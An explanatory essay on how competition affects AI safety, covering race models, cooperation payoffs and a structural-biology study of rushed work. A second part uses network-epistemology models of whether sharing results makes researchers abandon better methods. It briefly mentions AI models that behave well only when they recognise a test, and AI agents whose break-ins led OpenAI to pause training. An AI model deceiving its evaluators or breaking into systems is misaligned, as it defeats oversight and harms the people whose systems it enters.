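If researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems more reliable and give it to every developer, a developer can use it to make its planned system safer or to build a more powerful system at the same risk as before. The second response is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares it to seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which usually lose some but not all of their benefit this way. Competition makes the loss larger, because a company that keeps the extra safety may lose to one that trades it for performance.

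*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, models a case in which a safety improvement increases the total risk. Two rivals learn about a technology over time. In each round, each rival can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster.

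In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it. If the chance for the most powerful version is above about 20%, the rivals can both avoid using it, and if they draw level they use the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version throughout. A breakthrough that cut the most powerful version's chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the risk of each attempt by level rivals from 5% to 16%. Once rivals are using the most powerful version, further improvements reduce the risk.

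A complete reversal of this kind is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation, which developed its app with Trager using a related model, considers a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such an increase would require the safety improvement to work equally well at every level of performance and the race to have a particular mathematical form. A partial loss of the benefit is much more plausible.

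The size of the loss depends on how much risk developers were already taking. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can cannot easily turn extra safety into extra power, so a new method simply makes its systems safer. A moderately careful company has more room to take extra risks in response. If this is right, giving away a safety method does the most good among reckless developers, provided they can be persuaded to use it. Sharing methods would also work better alongside a limit on capability, which would stop companies from offsetting all of the extra safety by building more powerful models.

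In the simpler model with known capabilities, a small gap between teams is always more dangerous than a large one. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a tied race can also be safer than one with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating, and who would be less tempted to cheat after catching up. The results differ partly because Stafford and colleagues let a laggard wait, learn and catch up, while teams in the simpler model choose only once. Whether keeping one developer well ahead would make AI safer therefore depends on details of the race that nobody has measured.

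### When a company can afford to be careful

Even if everyone prefers a careful industry, a company may not want to be the only careful one. Askell and colleagues represent the choice with four payoffs. A company gets a if it and its rival are both careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, then it should be careful when

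pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose being careful is worth a = 10 to a company if its rival is careful and b = 0 if the rival is careless, while being careless is worth c = 8 and d = 4 in the same two cases. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 10p and being careless is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so the company should be careful if p is more than two thirds. If a regulator's fines reduce c to 6, p only needs to be more than one half. If c is 12, the company does better by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

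Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation from this inequality. The examples on the right apply them to arrangements that AI developers have tried or discussed.

| Condition | Change in the inequality | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher p | Outside evaluators who confirm that a rival keeps its promises |
| Shared upside | Higher a | Customers who pay more for systems they know to be safe |
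| Low exposure | Higher b | A commitment that lapses if rivals don't match it |
| Low advantage | Lower c | Fines or lawsuits against a company that cuts corners |
| Shared downside | Lower d | Evidence that an accident would hurt the whole industry |

Trust matters less when the payoffs already favour care. It can also spiral up or down, because each company responds to the other's conduct.

Axios describes the position of AI companies as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company gains more by racing ahead while the others slow down than by slowing down with them, so promises and goodwill are not enough and somebody has to change the payoffs. Many statements developers made in 2026 suggest a milder problem, in which each would slow down if it could be sure the others would. Nobody outside the companies knows which description is right, and the companies may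 not know either. The answer matters a lot for policy because verification might be enough to solve the milder problem, while the stricter one also needs penalties.

Modeling the decision to cooperate as a single choice may make cooperation look harder than it is, because AI companies deal with each other repeatedly and can later reward each other's care or punish carelessness. But Askell and colleagues point out that their model simplifies reality in several ways. Care comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

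### Assumptions that could be wrong

The link between competition and corner-cutting is partly built into the race models, so they can't show that it exists. When a team's score is capability minus safety, dropping a precaution always helps it win. This is realistic for precautions such as delaying a release to run more tests, but less so for methods that also improve the product. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to give harmful answers, so a company in a hurry would still do it. The models therefore apply best to safety work that customers wouldn't notice.

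They also mostly assume a race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues think AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, where each tries to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. Companies would still feel pressure to cut corners, especially when rivals are close, but falling behind once would matter less. A finish line is more plausible if AI can speed up its own development so much that a small lead becomes permanent. Amodei has said that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though it doesn't follow that the first company to benefit will stay ahead.

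In the worked example, the leader knows it is taking a 60% chance of disaster. Real developers have no such figure, so they have to judge the danger from imperfect tests, and they can honestly disagree about it. This probably makes a race more dangerous, because the company that most underestimates the risk has the least reason to slow down. It also means some corner-cutting comes from mistakes about risk, which better evidence could correct without any agreement between rivals.

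Finally, the simple race leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it harms may never have bought anything from the company, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company could pay.

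The percentages in these models therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates. The most trustworthy result is that risk rises, or at least doesn't fall, when rivals have more to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues all find this, even though their models differ on information and close races. Their agreement is some evidence for the result, although the models share several assumptions and Trager worked on two of them.

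### What racing did to structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines whether people actually behave this way in structural biology, a field where researchers can measure both the competition and the quality of the work. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure.

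The archive also contains objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined three: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside, and how many of the protein's angles are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks these itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them. The measures also don't depend on the protein's importance, so a sloppy structure of a famous protein scores badly.

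Hill and Stein used a project's importance as a stand-in for competition, because they could observe a race only after it had happened, and only if the losing team had deposited its structure. They measured importance by predicting how often other researchers would cite each protein's structure, using what scientists knew about the protein beforehand, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins with high predicted citations should attract more teams. If those teams hurry, the most important structures should have the lowest quality.

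They tested this on 20,434 first-time structures, comparing proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the less important projects ended in a race between teams, and the rate was nearly four percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists finished the important structures more than two months sooner, when the average project took about a year and nine months from data collection to submission. The important structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

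Important proteins might be harder to work with, but adjusting for protein size, a strong predictor of quality, made little difference to the results. Hill and Stein also compared projects run by the same lead scientist, which rules out the explanation that worse laboratories choose more important proteins. In that comparison, the quality gap was about half a standard deviation, but the difference in time shrank to about six weeks and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for lower quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that scientists rushed the stage Hill and Stein could time. Hill and Stein couldn't observe how long teams spent growing their crystals, which also affects quality.

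Structural genomics researchers provide a better test because they care less about publishing first. They receive government money to work out a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If important proteins were just harder to work out, these researchers should have the same trouble with them. Hill and Stein found that importance reduced quality less in this group, as we would expect if competition were responsible. However, the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how they handle important proteins.

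Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how important a project seemed and how much competition to expect. Researchers expected more important projects to be more competitive, and said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on projects they believed were very competitive. Random variation makes it much easier to identify the cause, but the researchers were only predicting their own behavior. The survey and the archive have different weaknesses and give the same result, so the overall case is fairly convincing.

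Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by producing better structures of the same proteins. It would have been cheaper for the first team to do the work properly, because improving a structure usually meant repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

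The study is strong evidence that professional pride and a concern for good work are not enough to stop skilled people from cutting corners in a race. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in AI. A biologist who publishes a poor structure does little harm, whereas an AI company could be harmed by a disaster it caused, so it has an extra reason to take care. But the prize in AI is far larger. Biologists also had a second chance to get the structures right, which a developer that loses control of a very capable system might not get.

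### What AI companies' own decisions show

No comparable study exists for AI companies, because there are few of them, they differ in many ways, and outsiders can't measure how much care they take. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed competition, and they are well placed to know, since they see decisions outsiders don't. But the explanation is also convenient for their employers, because it makes it look as if rivals forced them to continue.

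Independent experts are worried as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated about a 17% chance that such races would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced new safeguards. A catastrophe here means harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

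With practical safeguards in place, the experts still gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. They seem to regard racing as very dangerous but relatively easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, and surveys of informed opinion like this one cannot establish that competition has made any particular system less safe.

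Anthropic's policy changes come closer to showing that competition weakens safety commitments. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause, which would have applied whatever its competitors did. This fits the race models' predictions for a company with close rivals. A company that promises to pause alone risks falling behind if the others continue. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which would remove that risk.

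However, the sequence doesn't prove that competition caused the change. A company might also drop such a commitment because it now thinks the danger is smaller, because it can't tell when the conditions for a pause have been met, or because it wants the revenue, as it would even without rivals. Telling these explanations apart would require a similar company that faced less competition, or a record of the internal arguments. Even if competition was the cause, dropping a promise to pause removes a protection that might have mattered later, which is different from doing less safety work.

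Two other decisions, OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay, show that competitive pressure leaves companies some room to act alone. This contradicts the strongest version of the argument, that no company can ever risk stopping alone. But OpenAI paused only after its agents' break-ins, and Anthropic's delay is short. Neither decision shows that a company would give up its place at the frontier.

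Part of the pressure also comes from beliefs about who else might win. Amodei considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must be stopped from building powerful AI first. In the models, this corresponds to enmity towards particular rivals. An agreement among American companies could make them less afraid of each other, but it would do little to reduce their fear of authoritarian states, and might increase it if Chinese developers kept going.

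### Can competition make companies safer?

Competition may also encourage responsible practices. Amodei describes a race to the top in which companies copy such practices to avoid losing recruits, and he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but regards the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it.

Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to compete hard on capability to have the most influence on safety. If this makes its rivals hurry more than it makes them copy its precautions, the overall effect could be harmful. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy. Checking this would require comparing how quickly its practices spread to rivals with how much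 its models sped those rivals up, and the second is very hard to estimate.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer said in September 2026 that competition lowers the risk from AI. The same official raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. These positions are compatible because competition rewards safety when buyers can recognise a safer product, and regulation can make companies publish the information buyers need to judge safety.

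According to Askell and colleagues, if customers in ordinary markets know how safe each product is and care about it, unsafe products sell for less and damage the seller's reputation. A company with strong rivals then has more to lose from an unsafe product than a monopolist does, because its customers can go elsewhere. The race models leave this out, since a safer system in them is never more attractive to anyone until the race is over.

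Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot makes up facts, leaks private data or gives dangerous advice, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. Recruits can also see whether a company publishes its safety research. But hardly anyone outside a company can see how carefully it tests a new model before its own staff begin to use it. A company that skips some of those tests saves time and loses no customers, unless something goes badly wrong.

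## Can sharing results make researchers settle on the wrong method?

In the race models, AI developers have little reason to keep safety methods secret, because a safety method reveals little about who is ahead. Philosophers of science have found a different reason to worry about sharing. When researchers all see the same early results, one run of bad luck can make them all abandon a good method, and the mistake then goes undiscovered because nobody is still testing it. The argument comes from network epistemology, which mostly uses simulations to study how communication patterns affect what a group comes to believe. This does happen in the simulations, but the risk is large only when the better method is hard to recognise, and there are usually better ways to avoid it than keeping researchers uninformed.

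### Choosing between a known method and an uncertain one

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) applied it to scientists. In the model, researchers have an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They can learn about the new method only by using it. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler also has to play a machine to find out how often it pays.

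Each researcher starts with some level of confidence that the new method is better. Every round then has the same steps:

- Anyone more than 50% confident in the new method uses it, and everyone else uses the old one.
- Each researcher tries the chosen method a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
- Each researcher looks at their own results and their neighbours' results, and adjusts their confidence by Bayes' rule. Neighbours are simply the people whose results a researcher sees.

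Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one works 55% of the time if it is better and 45% if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. A researcher who is 60% confident has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She tries the new method ten times and it works three times. That is four more failures than successes, so her odds become

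1.5 × (9/11)^4 ≈ 0.67,

which is a confidence of about 40%. She goes back to the old method, and so does anyone who sees the same result and started below about 69%. None of them has reasoned badly. But even a method that works 55% of the time will do this badly, or worse, in about a tenth of all sets of ten trials.

How much harm this does depends on who hears about it. Suppose five researchers start out 30%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 65% confident in the new method, and the three above 50% test it. The 60% researcher gets three successes in ten, while the other two testers get five each, which leaves everyone's confidence unchanged. If all five see all the results, the testers drop to about 35%, 40% and 45%. Testing then stops for good, because they learn nothing about the new method by using the old one.

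Now the five sit in a circle, and each sees only the results of the people on either side. The 65% researcher is two seats away from the unlucky one, so she doesn't hear about the bad run. She stays at 65% and keeps testing. If the new method is better, her results may eventually persuade the others.

Zollman gives a similar example with four researchers, two of whom test the better method. There is a 16% chance that both get mildly discouraging results, in which case all four give up on the method after comparing notes. The more confident tester would have carried on if she had seen only her own results, because she would still have been about 56% confident in the method.

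When everyone sees everything, a short calculation gives the risk. Take a researcher with confidence c, and let r = (1 − c)/c be her odds against the new method. If the new method really is better, each trial multiplies r by 9/11 with probability 0.55 and by 11/9 with probability 0.45. Since 0.55 × 9/11 + 0.45 × 11/9 = 1, r stays the same on average however long she tests. She stops either because r has risen to 1 and she gives up, or because r has fallen almost to 0 and she is convinced. If she gives up with probability q, the average final value of r is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and this must equal the value she started with. So

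q = (1 − c)/c.

At 60% confidence, she has a two-thirds chance of eventually abandoning the better method, and at 90% the chance is one ninth. These figures assume that r rises to 1 in small steps. If she updates only after large batches of trials, r usually jumps past 1 when she gives up, so the true risk is lower.

Researchers who share everything have the same evidence, so the group's risk of settling on the wrong method equals that of its most confident member, who gives up last. If each researcher's starting confidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average risk for a group of N is roughly 1/(N − 1), or about 11% for ten researchers. Sharing less lowers the risk because the group then has several partly separate runs of evidence, and all of them must be misleading by chance before testing stops.

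### What Zollman found

Bala and Goyal had proved that, given mild assumptions about starting beliefs, an infinitely long line of researchers always finds the better method if each researcher sees only the people next to them. But the line can fail if it also contains a small "royal family" whose results everyone sees. Zollman wanted to know whether this also happens in small groups, and whether the royal family's special position is the cause.

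He simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three arrangements. In the cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, as in the circle of five. The wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everyone else. In the complete network, all researchers see each other's results. The new method was always slightly better, working 50.1% of the time, and each researcher made 1,000 trials a round. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old method or everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

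The cycle was the most reliable arrangement, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the group settled on the better method in about 97% of runs in a cycle and about 89% in a complete network, which matches the 11% risk from the calculation. Everyone in a complete network is equally central, so the main problem is how many people see each result, not the royal family's special position.

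To check this, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six researchers, 10,000 times each. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density (the share of possible links that exist), and sparser networks did better. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. About four times as many people changed method after disappointing results in highly connected groups than in sparse ones, and when only one person was still testing the new method, testing was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round.

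Sparse networks are more reliable but slower, because accurate results spread through them as slowly as misleading ones. The five fastest six-person networks were all complete or nearly so, and the most reliable took several times as long. Zollman doesn't say whether speed or reliability matters more. He suggests that a group that needs accuracy above all else should limit how much its members see of each other's results, while a group that is in a hurry, or whose first guesses are probably close to the truth, should share widely.

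In the model, researchers settle on the wrong method only when they abandon a better new one too early. When the old method is better, every network eventually settles on it, because anyone who wrongly prefers the new method keeps testing it and discovers the mistake. The model does not cover a familiar method that is worse than everyone thinks, because everyone in it already knows how good the old method is.

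In 2010 Zollman published a second version without that assumption. Researchers were unsure about both methods, whose true success rates were 50% and 49.9%, and the three arrangements ranked in the same order. He illustrated the model with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because he used a stain that shows them poorly. Doctors kept treating ulcers as a problem of excess acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, starting in the 1980s, convinced them that a bacterium was the main cause. Zollman suggested that medicine might have corrected the error sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study. But the history fits the model less well than it seems to, because medical papers from the decade before 1954 suggest that researchers had already lost interest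 in bacteria by the time Palmer published.

### Where the effect disappears

A success rate of 50.1% against 50% is a tiny difference. Zollman had written that the networks rank in the same order whatever the settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with groups of 4 to 100, varying the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 70%. They found no visible difference between the networks over most of the range, and where one appeared, the sparse network always did better.

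The table shows how quickly the effect fades for ten researchers running 1,000 trials a round. The middle column is a simple calculation of how often a round of testing makes the better method look worse than the old one.

| Success rate of the better method | Chance of fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
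| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

Misleading results are common in the first case and rare in the last, so in the last case a sparse network has few misleading results to keep from spreading. The number of trials matters for the same reason. Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches of trials, which are more often misleading, increase the advantage of sparse networks.

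Larger groups also do well however they communicate. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, groups in the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in the cycle always found it but took 1,977 rounds, and hardly anyone would wait about a hundred times as long to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

The calculation suggests that large groups succeed because their members start with varied opinions, whereas Rosenstock and colleagues credit the extra data. For 100 researchers who share everything, 1/(N − 1) is about 1%, almost exactly the error rate in the simulation, and the formula doesn't include how much data they collect. The error rate is low because, among 100 people with random opinions, at least one will probably start out about 99% sure of the new method and keep testing through a long run of bad luck. If that is right,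 a large field is safe only when its members' initial opinions vary, and a hundred people who trained together and agree with each other would have much less protection.

*Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) gives some support to this reading. In its model, researchers start with weak opinions about both methods, which a few results can overturn. In a group of 48 where 78% of the possible links existed, the entire group chose the worse method in about a quarter of runs, so size alone did not protect it. In the sparsest networks of 48, typically about 80% of the members had found the better method after 2,000 rounds, and the rest had not learned of it. The average success rate was about the same in both cases, but members of the dense network succeeded or failed together, while the sparse one nearly always had a majority who were right.

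For groups this large, Jonard and colleagues got the best results from an intermediate density, about 35% of possible links after 2,000 rounds and 20% after 10,000. Less communication was always better only in groups of up to 8 after 2,000 rounds and up to 12 after 10,000.

This doesn't refute Zollman's result, but anyone who applies it has to show that their problem is hard in the way the result requires. That is difficult because nobody knows which of the model's settings correspond to which real field. Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by giving each researcher less of it.

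### Other ways to keep several methods alive

In all these models, transient diversity protects the group, which means that researchers try different approaches for long enough to test the options and then agree on the best one. Restricting communication is only one way to achieve this.

Stubbornness also keeps researchers from giving up on a method too soon. In the 2010 version of his model, Zollman gave seven researchers stronger and stronger starting opinions, as though each had already seen a large number of trials. When the imaginary trials averaged about 3,000, or three rounds' worth of data, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did about equally well. With still stronger opinions, the complete network became the best of the three. Stubborn researchers need a lot of evidence to change their minds when they are wrong, and the complete network gives them the most.

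Zollman warned against combining the two remedies because stubborn researchers in a cycle often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, and some were still using the worse method. A field that encourages strong convictions and also restricts what people can read may keep a variety of methods forever without learning which method is better. Simulations of confirmation bias, the habit of paying more attention to evidence that fits what one already believes, show a similar pattern. A little helps a group explore, but a lot splits the group into camps that never agree. In any case, nobody can adjust a profession's stubbornness to the right level.

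A more practical remedy is to have researchers test methods they don't expect to be the best. Rosenstock and colleagues reran another model, by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. When they did so 5% of the time, the cycle did better than the complete network. At 35%, the complete network did better, because the group explored enough without limiting who saw whose results. The difference again shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

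Each researcher would prefer someone else to do the exploring, because everyone learns from a test of an unpopular method but only the person who runs it spends time on it. Funders can change this by giving most of their money to the leading approach and reserving some for the others, by protecting a laboratory that works on a neglected idea with a long contract, or by drawing lots among credible proposals when experts disagree about which is best. Since everyone can still read all the results, grants are a better tool than secrecy, provided the funder can tell a promising neglected idea from a bad one.

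Higher standards of evidence would also help. In the worked example, a method that works 55% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials, but only about a 13% chance of succeeding fewer than fifty times in a hundred. If researchers agreed to finish the hundred trials before abandoning any method, they would avoid many mistaken rejections.

Researchers can also work in separate groups. Jonard and colleagues divided 96 researchers into tightly connected groups and redirected some of the links at random to other groups. Groups of 12 to 24 with about a tenth of their links redirected did very well. Each group could pursue its own approach for a while, and the outside links corrected groups that had settled on the wrong method.

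Astronomers deliberately did something similar when the Event Horizon Telescope project prepared its image of a black hole. Four teams worked on the data without talking to each other, each with its own technique, and compared images only when they had finished. They lost little by this because the isolation was temporary and they shared everything afterwards. The teams wanted independent checks on one result, which is slightly different from Zollman's aim of keeping researchers working on rival methods.

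Separation is less attractive when it comes from distrust or secrecy. Simulated groups that moderately distrust each other can explore more and learn better, but strong distrust leaves them permanently divided. A small group that reads everyone else's results and publishes none of its own tends to find the better method more often than the rest do. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer trying different things, and the secretive group learns from their efforts. This gives a company a reason to withhold its results whether or not doing so serves the public good.

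Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, suggest having each researcher consider a variety of theories. Their simulated scientists hold two theories of burning at once. In one theory, a burning substance releases phlogiston and should get lighter, and in the other, it takes up oxygen and should get heavier. The scientists score both theories against every observation, so they keep gathering evidence about an unpopular theory and the trap in the bandit model doesn't arise. When the simulated evidence changed, the community went through a period of doubt and then switched theories.

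The result also depended on what the scientists told each other. All of them started out undecided between the theories, and half could measure only the gas while the other half could measure only the change in mass. When they shared what each theory predicted but not which theory they favoured, those measuring gas came to favour phlogiston and those measuring mass came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen, which was correct. Sharing preferences could presumably spread a wrong conclusion just as well. Holding two theories at once fully solves the problem only when one observation bears on both. This is often true of explanations, but less often true of techniques that somebody has to build and try.

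Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare five influences on a group's accuracy, including its size, the strength of its members' opinions and how they learn. They conclude that cutting connections between members is only one way to improve accuracy, and that improvements often use up a lot of resources. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, now takes much the same view. He writes that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. He considers it well supported, by both models and experiments with people, that variety helps with hard problems. But it has little value with easy ones, and many of the social arrangements that preserve it delay agreement or divide the community. He treats how to maintain variety as an open research question.

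### How well a handful of AI companies fits the model

AI safety has several of the features that make the effect strong, including a small number of frontier developers. If four companies each backed a single method and saw all the others' results, the calculation would give about a 29% chance that they would all abandon a better method. This figure depends on random starting opinions and very weak evidence, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows that a group of four is much more likely to make this mistake than a group of a hundred.

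The evidence is also weak for the failures people worry about most, because those failures are rare. Suppose one safety method lets a model do something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, a second method halves that rate, and a company tests each on 1,000 tasks. The second method will show fewer failures only about 47% of the time, the two will tie about 35% of the time, and the better method will look worse about 18% of the time. Testers can get better evidence by searching for the situations most likely to cause trouble, but then they have to guess what those situations are.

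Even a clear result may be misleading. In the bandit model, every observed success is real, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studied this kind of problem in 2,301 simulations. The simulated scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, and they nearly always overrated their theories. When they preferred to copy colleagues whose theories looked successful, they got rid of bad theories efficiently but explored a narrower range and missed better ones. The overconfidence was worse on more complex problems. A flawed safety method that does well on the standard tests could spread through the industry in the same way, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the flaw.

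Companies that keep their results secret can still settle on the wrong method, because they can often see which methods their rivals use without seeing how well those methods work. Zollman's survey illustrates the problem with an example in which people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Each person privately draws three marbles from a bag and then announces which colour they think is more common in it. Suppose you draw two blue and one red after three people have said "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs your own draw, and the second speaker's answer then makes red more likely. So you say "red", and the people after you reason the same way. The group can end up wrong even when its marbles, taken together, point to the right answer. Showing each other the marbles would avoid the problem. An AI company that adopts a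 method because three rivals have adopted it is in a similar position, and its choice would be better informed if the rivals published their results.

Other features of the industry weaken the effect. A frontier developer employs many teams, which can pursue several approaches at once, and it layers methods instead of choosing one, so a disappointing result for one approach need not end work on it. Academics and small laboratories can also continue with a method that the big companies have dropped, although they may be unable to test it on the most capable models. Restricting communication could also make the field take many times as long to agree on what works, which is too slow if dangerous capabilities may arrive within a few years.

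The protection large staffs give depends on whether their researchers really disagree. Teams inside one company read the same internal results and compete for the same computing power, so management may cut all the unpopular projects at once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture.

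AI agents could make it much easier to try a variety of methods. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that they can explore alternative approaches in parallel, so that a detour that would take human researchers years takes only some computing time. An agent can also keep testing an unfashionable method without the career risk a human researcher would face. But the paper argues for a community of different models, and the models do need to differ. A thousand copies of one model would collect a lot of data, but they would start from much the same opinions, and few would keep testing a method after bad early results.

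## Do real groups search better when they share less?

In the bandit simulations, misleading early results can lead a group to abandon a good method, so better tests reduce the danger. But even when every result is accurate, a group can settle on a poor method if its members improve their methods step by step and copy whoever is ahead. Several research teams have tested this on real people. Groups that shared less did better in some experiments and worse in others, and differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement.

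### Search on a rugged landscape

Suppose two chemists, Ann and Ben, want a hard-wearing paint and can use any combination of three additives, X, Y and Z. Paint with only X scores 6 out of 10, and paint with only Z scores 9. Paint with X and Y scores 7, and paint with Y and Z scores 5. Every other combination scores 4 or less. The chemists don't know these scores in advance. They add or remove one additive at a time and keep a change only if the paint improves.

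Ann starts with a paint recipe of X, which scores 6, and Ben starts with Y and Z, which scores 5. If they compare notes immediately, Ben switches to Ann's recipe. Both then add Y, reach 7 and stop, since any single change from there makes the paint worse. If they work alone for one step first, Ann still reaches 7, but Ben drops Y and reaches 9, and Ann can then copy him. More careful measurement wouldn't have helped them when they shared immediately, because the scores were already exact.

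Researchers picture this kind of problem as a landscape, in which each possible solution is a place and its height is its quality. A rugged landscape has several peaks, and someone who only ever climbs may get stuck on a low one. In a common simulated version, a solution is a set of 15 yes-or-no choices, so there are 32,768 possible solutions. If each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others, there is one peak, and anyone who keeps improving will reach it. There are many peaks when the value of each choice depends on seven others.

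*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated groups searching rugged landscapes. Each agent copied its best-performing neighbour if that neighbour was ahead, and otherwise tried changing one element of its own solution. When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then got stuck because all its members were on the same peak. When agents could see only those nearest to them, good solutions spread slowly and the group was behind at first, but its members explored more peaks and found better solutions in the long run.

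If a group needs only one excellent solution, copying can be worse than no contact. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups of 16 agents on a rugged landscape. The best solution in groups that only copied was worse than the best one found by 16 agents who never communicated. However, copying raised the average quality of solutions, because agents with poor solutions could adopt better ones.

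### What happened when people did the searching

In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked students to guess numbers for points. After each round, students saw their own score and their neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups with more long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, while groups organised into local clusters did better on problems that rewarded broad exploration. In *Learning along with others*, Goldstone and colleagues (2013) also found, across a series of experiments and simulations, that keeping people in local neighbourhoods helps more when the best solution is harder to find.

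In the largest experiment, groups searched better when information spread faster. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. They designed the map to be rugged, with a main peak partly hidden by random bumps, and compared eight networks. Each person could see three others in every network, but information could reach the whole group in fewer steps in some networks than in others. Mason and Watts had expected the slower networks to do better on a problem like this. People who shared information also did better on average than people who worked alone.

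In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) used a task in which inventions build on each other. Players combined ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for a virus. They began with six ingredients, and certain combinations unlocked new ones along two separate paths. The next level required the third discovery from both paths. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part in groups of six, and each student had 72 trials.

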